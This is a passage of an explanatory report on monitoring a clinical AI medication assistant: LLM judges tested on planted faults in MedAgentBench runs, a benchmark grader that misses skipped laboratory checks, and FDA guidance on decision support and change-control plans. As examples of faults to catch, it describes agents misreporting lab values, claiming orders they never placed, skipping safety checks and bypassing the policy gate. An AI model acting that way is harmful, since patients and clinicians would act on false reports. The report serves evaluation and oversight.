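Some faults can occur even when every receipt is in order. The assistant may order potassium without first looking up the patient's potassium level, because nobody wrote a rule requiring it, or it may tell the nurse that the eGFR is 42 when the record shows 24. A clinic could use an LLM judge to review finished runs for these faults.

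The share of faulty runs that a judge flags can be badly misleading unless the judge is also tested on correct runs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested judges on simulated customer service. One small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged all 100 of the correct ones, so its warnings were no help in telling them apart.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) applied Mohammadi's remedy to medicine. She started with correct runs from MedAgentBench, a simulated health record in which agents look up results and place orders. She then made copies with one error each, producing 416 faulty runs with eight types of fault. Six open-weight models judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

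Her measure, paired discrimination or Δ, compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

Δ = (pairs where the judge flags only the faulty run − pairs where it flags only the correct run) ÷ all pairs

Suppose there are 100 pairs. The judge flags both runs in 40 pairs, only the faulty run in 30, only the correct run in 10 and neither in 20. It has flagged 70 of the 100 faulty runs but also 50 of the 100 correct ones, and Δ is (30 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.20. A judge that flags every run gets a Δ of 0, and a perfect judge gets 1.

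### What the judges needed to see

Many faults don't change the agent's final answer. An agent that skips a kidney test and then places the order still reports that it placed the order. A judge who sees only the task and the answer can't tell this run from a correct one, because the text is the same. As expected, Δ for these faults was −0.01. Yet the judges flagged 56% of the correct runs.

Showing the judges the agent's tool calls raised Δ for these faults to between 0.46 and 0.49, but the judges still flagged around 40% of correct runs. Also showing them the data the record returned raised Δ to 0.81 and cut false alarms to 7%. Rewording the judges' instructions made much less difference.

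Adding the agent's own reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered Δ by 0.18 for values that the agent had misreported. The agent's explanation may have made the wrong number seem plausible. In nine of 40 reviewed cases where a judge had called a faulty run safe, the judge had written in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record.

### The grader, the checker and the judges

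Ghafouri also compared the judges with two programs. One was the benchmark's own grader, which has access to the reference answers. The other was a checker that applied fixed rules, testing, for example, whether the agent had fetched the required laboratory result before ordering. The table shows the share of faults that each caught. In the last column, a fault counts as caught if most of the six judges flagged it.

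| Fault | Number | Grader | Checker | Most judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
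| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, because it evaluates only the final result and not the steps that led to it. An agent could therefore score well on this benchmark while routinely skipping the test that makes an order safe.

The checker and a majority of the judges together caught 97% of the faults. The table shows that for every type of fault except misreported values, either the checker or the judges caught 100%, so the roughly 12 missed faults were all misreported values. They therefore missed about one in five misreported values, which is a serious gap if a nurse relies on the assistant to read out an eGFR.

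Adding more judges was much less useful than adding the checker. The six judges tended to make the same mistakes, so combining them gave a Δ of about 0.85, close to the 0.81 for the best one alone. Medical training didn't help either. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models caught all nine.

### How far to trust the 97%

The checker's false-alarm rate is unknown. Ghafouri accepted a run as correct only if the checker had passed it, so none of the correct runs could include a false alarm. She also wrote the faults and the rules for detecting them, which makes the checker's perfect scores on five fault types less impressive.

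Her test on unmodified runs gives some reassurance that the checker doesn't flag much harmless work. It flagged nine of the 587 runs that the grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never fetched the result that would justify that decision, so these look like real lapses. Of all 1,260 runs, including those the grader had rejected, 25% broke at least one of the checker's rules. A real clinic's records are messier, and the same rules might well flag more harmless work there.

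The medication results have a weaker basis than the rest. Scripts, not agents, produced 32 of the 34 correct runs with medication orders. Ghafouri assigned each fault's severity by rule, and no clinicians reviewed the ratings. Only 12 faults were in the most dangerous class. All the tasks were short, and each faulty run contained a single planted error, whereas real mistakes may be subtler or come in groups.

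False alarms would matter more in practice than in the experiment, where faulty runs outnumbered correct ones. Ghafouri estimates that only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be genuine if 1% of real runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. A pharmacist could tolerate three false alarms for every real one at four warnings a day, but probably not at 400.

Judges are also poor at noticing what is missing from a text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on AI-written clinical notes. It measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below a sound version of the same note, so 0.5 is chance. The rate was 0.79–0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered content, but only 0.50–0.63 when it left something out. Better wording and voting didn't solve the problem.

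Changing the task did help. Fox and colleagues had the judge list the facts in the consultation transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. A clinic could use the same method on the assistant's conversations. The list for the patient on warfarin would include her black stools, and the judge would then have to say whether the assistant had alerted a doctor.

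## What do regulators require of these controls and of changes to them?

Under US law, any duty to test a policy gate, keep records or seek permission for an update depends first on whether the tool is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless an exemption applies. The EU and Britain have their own device laws, so a tool that is exempt in the US may still count as a device there.

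### Which functions are medical devices?

The most relevant exemption covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about a patient's care. Congress created it in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January, explains how it interprets the law. A function is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

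1. It does not process a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic instrument or a pattern such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

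A single laboratory result, such as an eGFR of 24, counts as medical information, so reading it does not break the first condition. One product can contain both exempt and device functions. For the clinic's assistant, the guidance suggests the following.

| What the assistant does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the nurse that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin | Exempt | Interaction warnings are among the FDA's exempt examples |
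| Lists several suitable painkillers for the nurse | Exempt | The nurse chooses between options |
| Recommends only paracetamol to the nurse | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | This applies if no other option is clinically appropriate |
| Tells the patient what to take | Device | The exemption covers only advice to professionals |
| Raises an urgent alert about black stools | Device | The nurse has too little time to review the basis |
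| Assesses a photograph of a rash | Device | It analyses a medical image |
| Places the order itself | Probably a device | It acts instead of recommending |

The first three rows also assume that the assistant meets the fourth condition, which is harder for a language model than for a fixed rule. The FDA recommends that the maker describe how it developed and validated the software and what data it relied on, and that the output show any missing or corrupted values. A gate that reports "no recent eGFR" follows the recommendation on missing values. But a company that rents a model usually can't describe the data used to develop it, and the reasons a model gives for its advice may not be what produced the advice.

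The FDA does not exempt time-critical functions, such as urgent alerts, from regulation because people rely too much on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. That is a sensible reason to regulate these alerts, but the rule also gives a maker who wants to stay exempt a reason to leave them out.

It is unclear whether the gate itself is exempt. The FDA's examples of exempt drug-safety software all notify a professional, and none of them blocks an order. A gate that a doctor can override probably has a stronger case for exemption than one that nobody can override.

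If every function is exempt, the FDA's device rules don't apply. A clinic that wants decision receipts or notice of updates then has to require them in its contract with the vendor.

### What a change control plan allows

A device maker normally needs a new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get specific changes authorised in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025, so a maker should check the details that follow against the newer edition.

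The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed beforehand, and release it. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the maker later carries out a listed change by the agreed method and the device passes the tests, the maker documents the change and releases it without a new submission. If the device fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records it and does not release the change.

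According to the FDA, departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for a product that is illegal to sell. The agency can respond with measures such as seizure or a court injunction.

Three kinds of change may suit a plan: improvements in measured performance, new sources or formats of input, and use in a particular group within the population the device already serves. Each change must be specific and testable, and must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA wrote most of this advice for makers who retrain their own models. The advice does not cover prompts, retrieval libraries or tool calls, so a company that sells an LLM tool has to work out how it applies to them.

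### A model update

Suppose a company sells the medication assistant as an authorised device and wants to move to the next version of a hosted model. Its plan lists this change and keeps the same patients and tasks. The protocol includes 300 test conversations in which the assistant should raise an emergency alert, and it allows at most five misses.

The original version missed three alerts. The new one gives better advice on painkillers but misses nine, so it fails, and the company cannot release it under the plan.

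The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the original and the version before it. Comparing it with the original can reveal small losses that have added up over several updates. If each update is allowed to raise the share of missed alerts by one percentage point, five updates could raise it by five points even though each one passed its comparison with the previous version.

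The FDA also asks how makers will avoid learning too much about the test data when they use it repeatedly. This is a danger with language models because developers can keep rewording the prompt until the new model passes the same 300 conversations. The company should therefore write some new conversations for each update and withhold them from the people who edit the prompt.

The guidance is silent on three points that matter here:

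- The FDA expects test data to be independent of training data, but a company that rents a model may be unable to find out whether its test cases were in the supplier's training data.
- A model that doesn't exist yet is hard to describe in advance, and it is unclear whether "the next version from this supplier" is specific enough.
- The supplier may update the model without asking. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) also raises this problem.

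An unannounced model update would reach patients before the company had run its tests, which looks like a departure from the plan. A company that relies on such a plan should therefore request a dated version of the model.

### A prompt edit

How the FDA treats an edit depends on whether it could significantly affect safety, not on its size. If the company corrects a telephone number in the prompt, it only has to record the change. If it adds "keep answers under 80 words", the assistant may start leaving out warnings. That could significantly affect safety, so the edit needs either a plan that covers it or a new submission.

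A plan could list "changes to the length and tone of answers". The protocol would require the company to rerun every safety test after each edit and confirm that the output check can still find the part of the answer it inspects. These steps are needed because nobody can judge the effect of an edit just by reading it. In the Kawasaki disease test, for example, one choice of prompt almost eliminated GPT-4o's disclaimers.

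The guidance doesn't settle whether "length and tone" is specific enough, or how a company should decide that an edit is too minor to need a plan. The second question matters more because the company makes that decision itself. If it wrongly treats the 80-word limit as minor, it may never run the agreed tests.

When an edit to a prompt causes harm, restoring the previous version is often the quickest remedy. The FDA asks makers whether they have criteria or a plan for such a rollback, and how the device will show users which version produced an output. With that information, a clinic could find every answer the bad prompt had affected.

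### A new tool

If the company connects the assistant to a second laboratory that reports eGFR in the same units, a plan can cover the change because the new source provides the same kind of input. The protocol should include a test in which the eGFR is missing or arrives under another field name, since either could make the gate fail open.

If the FDA authorised the assistant only to make recommendations, the company would almost certainly need a new submission to add a tool that places orders. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains software that detects when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The new version detects instability as well as before, but it can also predict it. The maker needs a new submission to claim this ability, because the plan did not cover prediction. Moving from recommending drugs to ordering them is a larger change than adding prediction.

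The guidance gives little help with changes that fall between these cases, such as when a vendor gives a read-only tool permission to write to the record or a hospital connects its own tool to the assistant. The FDA allows a plan to include changes that differ between hospitals if the plan states the local conditions that justify them. But the FDA addresses its advice to manufacturers and does not explain how to treat a tool that the hospital adds itself.

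### Do the rules require a gate?

Neither guidance document recommends complete mediation, in which every action must pass through the policy gate. The FDA mainly wants evidence that the device performs well, records of each change and a controlled method for making changes. These are useful, but a device could satisfy all three and still have a second path to the order system that bypasses the gate. If the assistant rarely uses that path, a few hundred test requests may well not trigger it.

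The FDA does not require checks to fail closed either. It comes closest when it asks how makers of reusable equipment will verify critical safety features, such as alarms, after an update. A check can pass that test and still let an order through when the check times out. For exempt decision support, the FDA recommends telling the professional about missing data, but it does not recommend holding the order.

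The FDA asks makers what stops someone from maliciously adding or deleting training, tuning or test data, and refers them to its separate cybersecurity guidance for the security of updates. The question about data does not cover text the model reads while in use, such as a discharge letter, so a maker could answer it fully and still have no defence against prompt injection.

The company can still use the plan to make complete mediation binding indirectly. It can write into its own protocol that it will not release an update if the path test finds any route around the gate, or if the gate fails to hold an NSAID order when the eGFR is missing. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, releasing an update that fails either test would depart from it, with the legal consequences described above. These commitments would not cover changes too minor to need a submission, so the company should run the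 path test on those too.

The layered workflow from Goh and colleagues comes closer to requiring a gate, but it is an academic proposal with no legal force. Its scope check would stop the medication assistant from using a billing tool. It would still let the assistant order ibuprofen for the patient on warfarin, because ordering drugs is within the assistant's scope. The clinician who approves the order would have to notice the drug interaction.

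Before a tool goes live, they also want a clinical governance committee to oversee the evaluation of its medical performance, alongside the IT security team's checks on the model. A hospital that adopts this arrangement should name someone to check the gate, since a way to bypass it is both a security fault and a clinical risk.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for feedback on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper recognises that a device can change through its model, prompts, retrieval, guardrails or orchestration. If the FDA bases a rule on that list, makers could hardly argue that it covers only retrained models.

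The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA is considering how to assess whole conversations, which may begin with general information and end with a direct instruction, a shift that tests of single answers miss. The agency also questions whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes advice to a patient any less directive.

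The FDA is considering a pre-sale evaluation based on how the medical profession assesses doctors, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Developers would test a device's knowledge, safety behaviour and, if it acts on its own, its ability to carry out multi-step tasks. They would then confirm the results in clinical settings.

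The comparison with doctors is reasonable for medical knowledge, because nobody can test every question a patient might ask. It works less well for access to the record. Unlike an examiner, who can't list everything a doctor might do, a developer can list every login that can place an order. A program can then check them all, so there is little reason to estimate from a sample.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could get useful tools to patients sooner, but ordinary monitoring will not reveal a silent bypass. If the FDA does so, it should require makers to compare orders with decision receipts.

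None of this is binding yet. The paper contains 26 questions, and the FDA set a comment deadline of 19 October 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance on generative AI in general and on narrower topics.

### Should the law require these properties?

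The argument for a binding requirement is strongest for complete mediation of orders. A hospital usually can't inspect a vendor's code, and good average test results don't show whether a path around the gate exists. Anderson described the principle in 1972, and it is well understood. It does not depend on which model a tool uses, so a new model would not make the requirement obsolete.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, so it has an interest in lighter rules. But it says the framework could be wrong "in either direction", and it supports judging risk by a tool's independence and potential harm.

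Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support argued that the agency had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that the approach in the FDA's new discussion paper would almost certainly require changes to the law.

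Guidance can also change quickly. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the January revision without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of that size. If a requirement exists only in guidance, the FDA could remove it the same way.

The worry that rules would freeze immature designs is justified for some controls. For example, a rule requiring CaMeL's separation of planning and reading would impose a design that still prevents many tasks from being completed, when better versions may appear within a year. Requiring an LLM judge would be just as unwise, because judges vary so much in what they miss.

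A law can avoid this by stating the required result and leaving the design to the maker. It could require that no software place an order without passing a check, and that the maker prove this again after every change. The maker could then meet the requirement with a proxy, a gate inside the order system, or a design that doesn't exist yet.

Failing closed needs a more flexible rule, because it suits drug orders but not emergency alerts. The law could instead require makers to state what each function does when a check fails, and to test that it does so. Hospitals can already make both requirements a condition of purchase.
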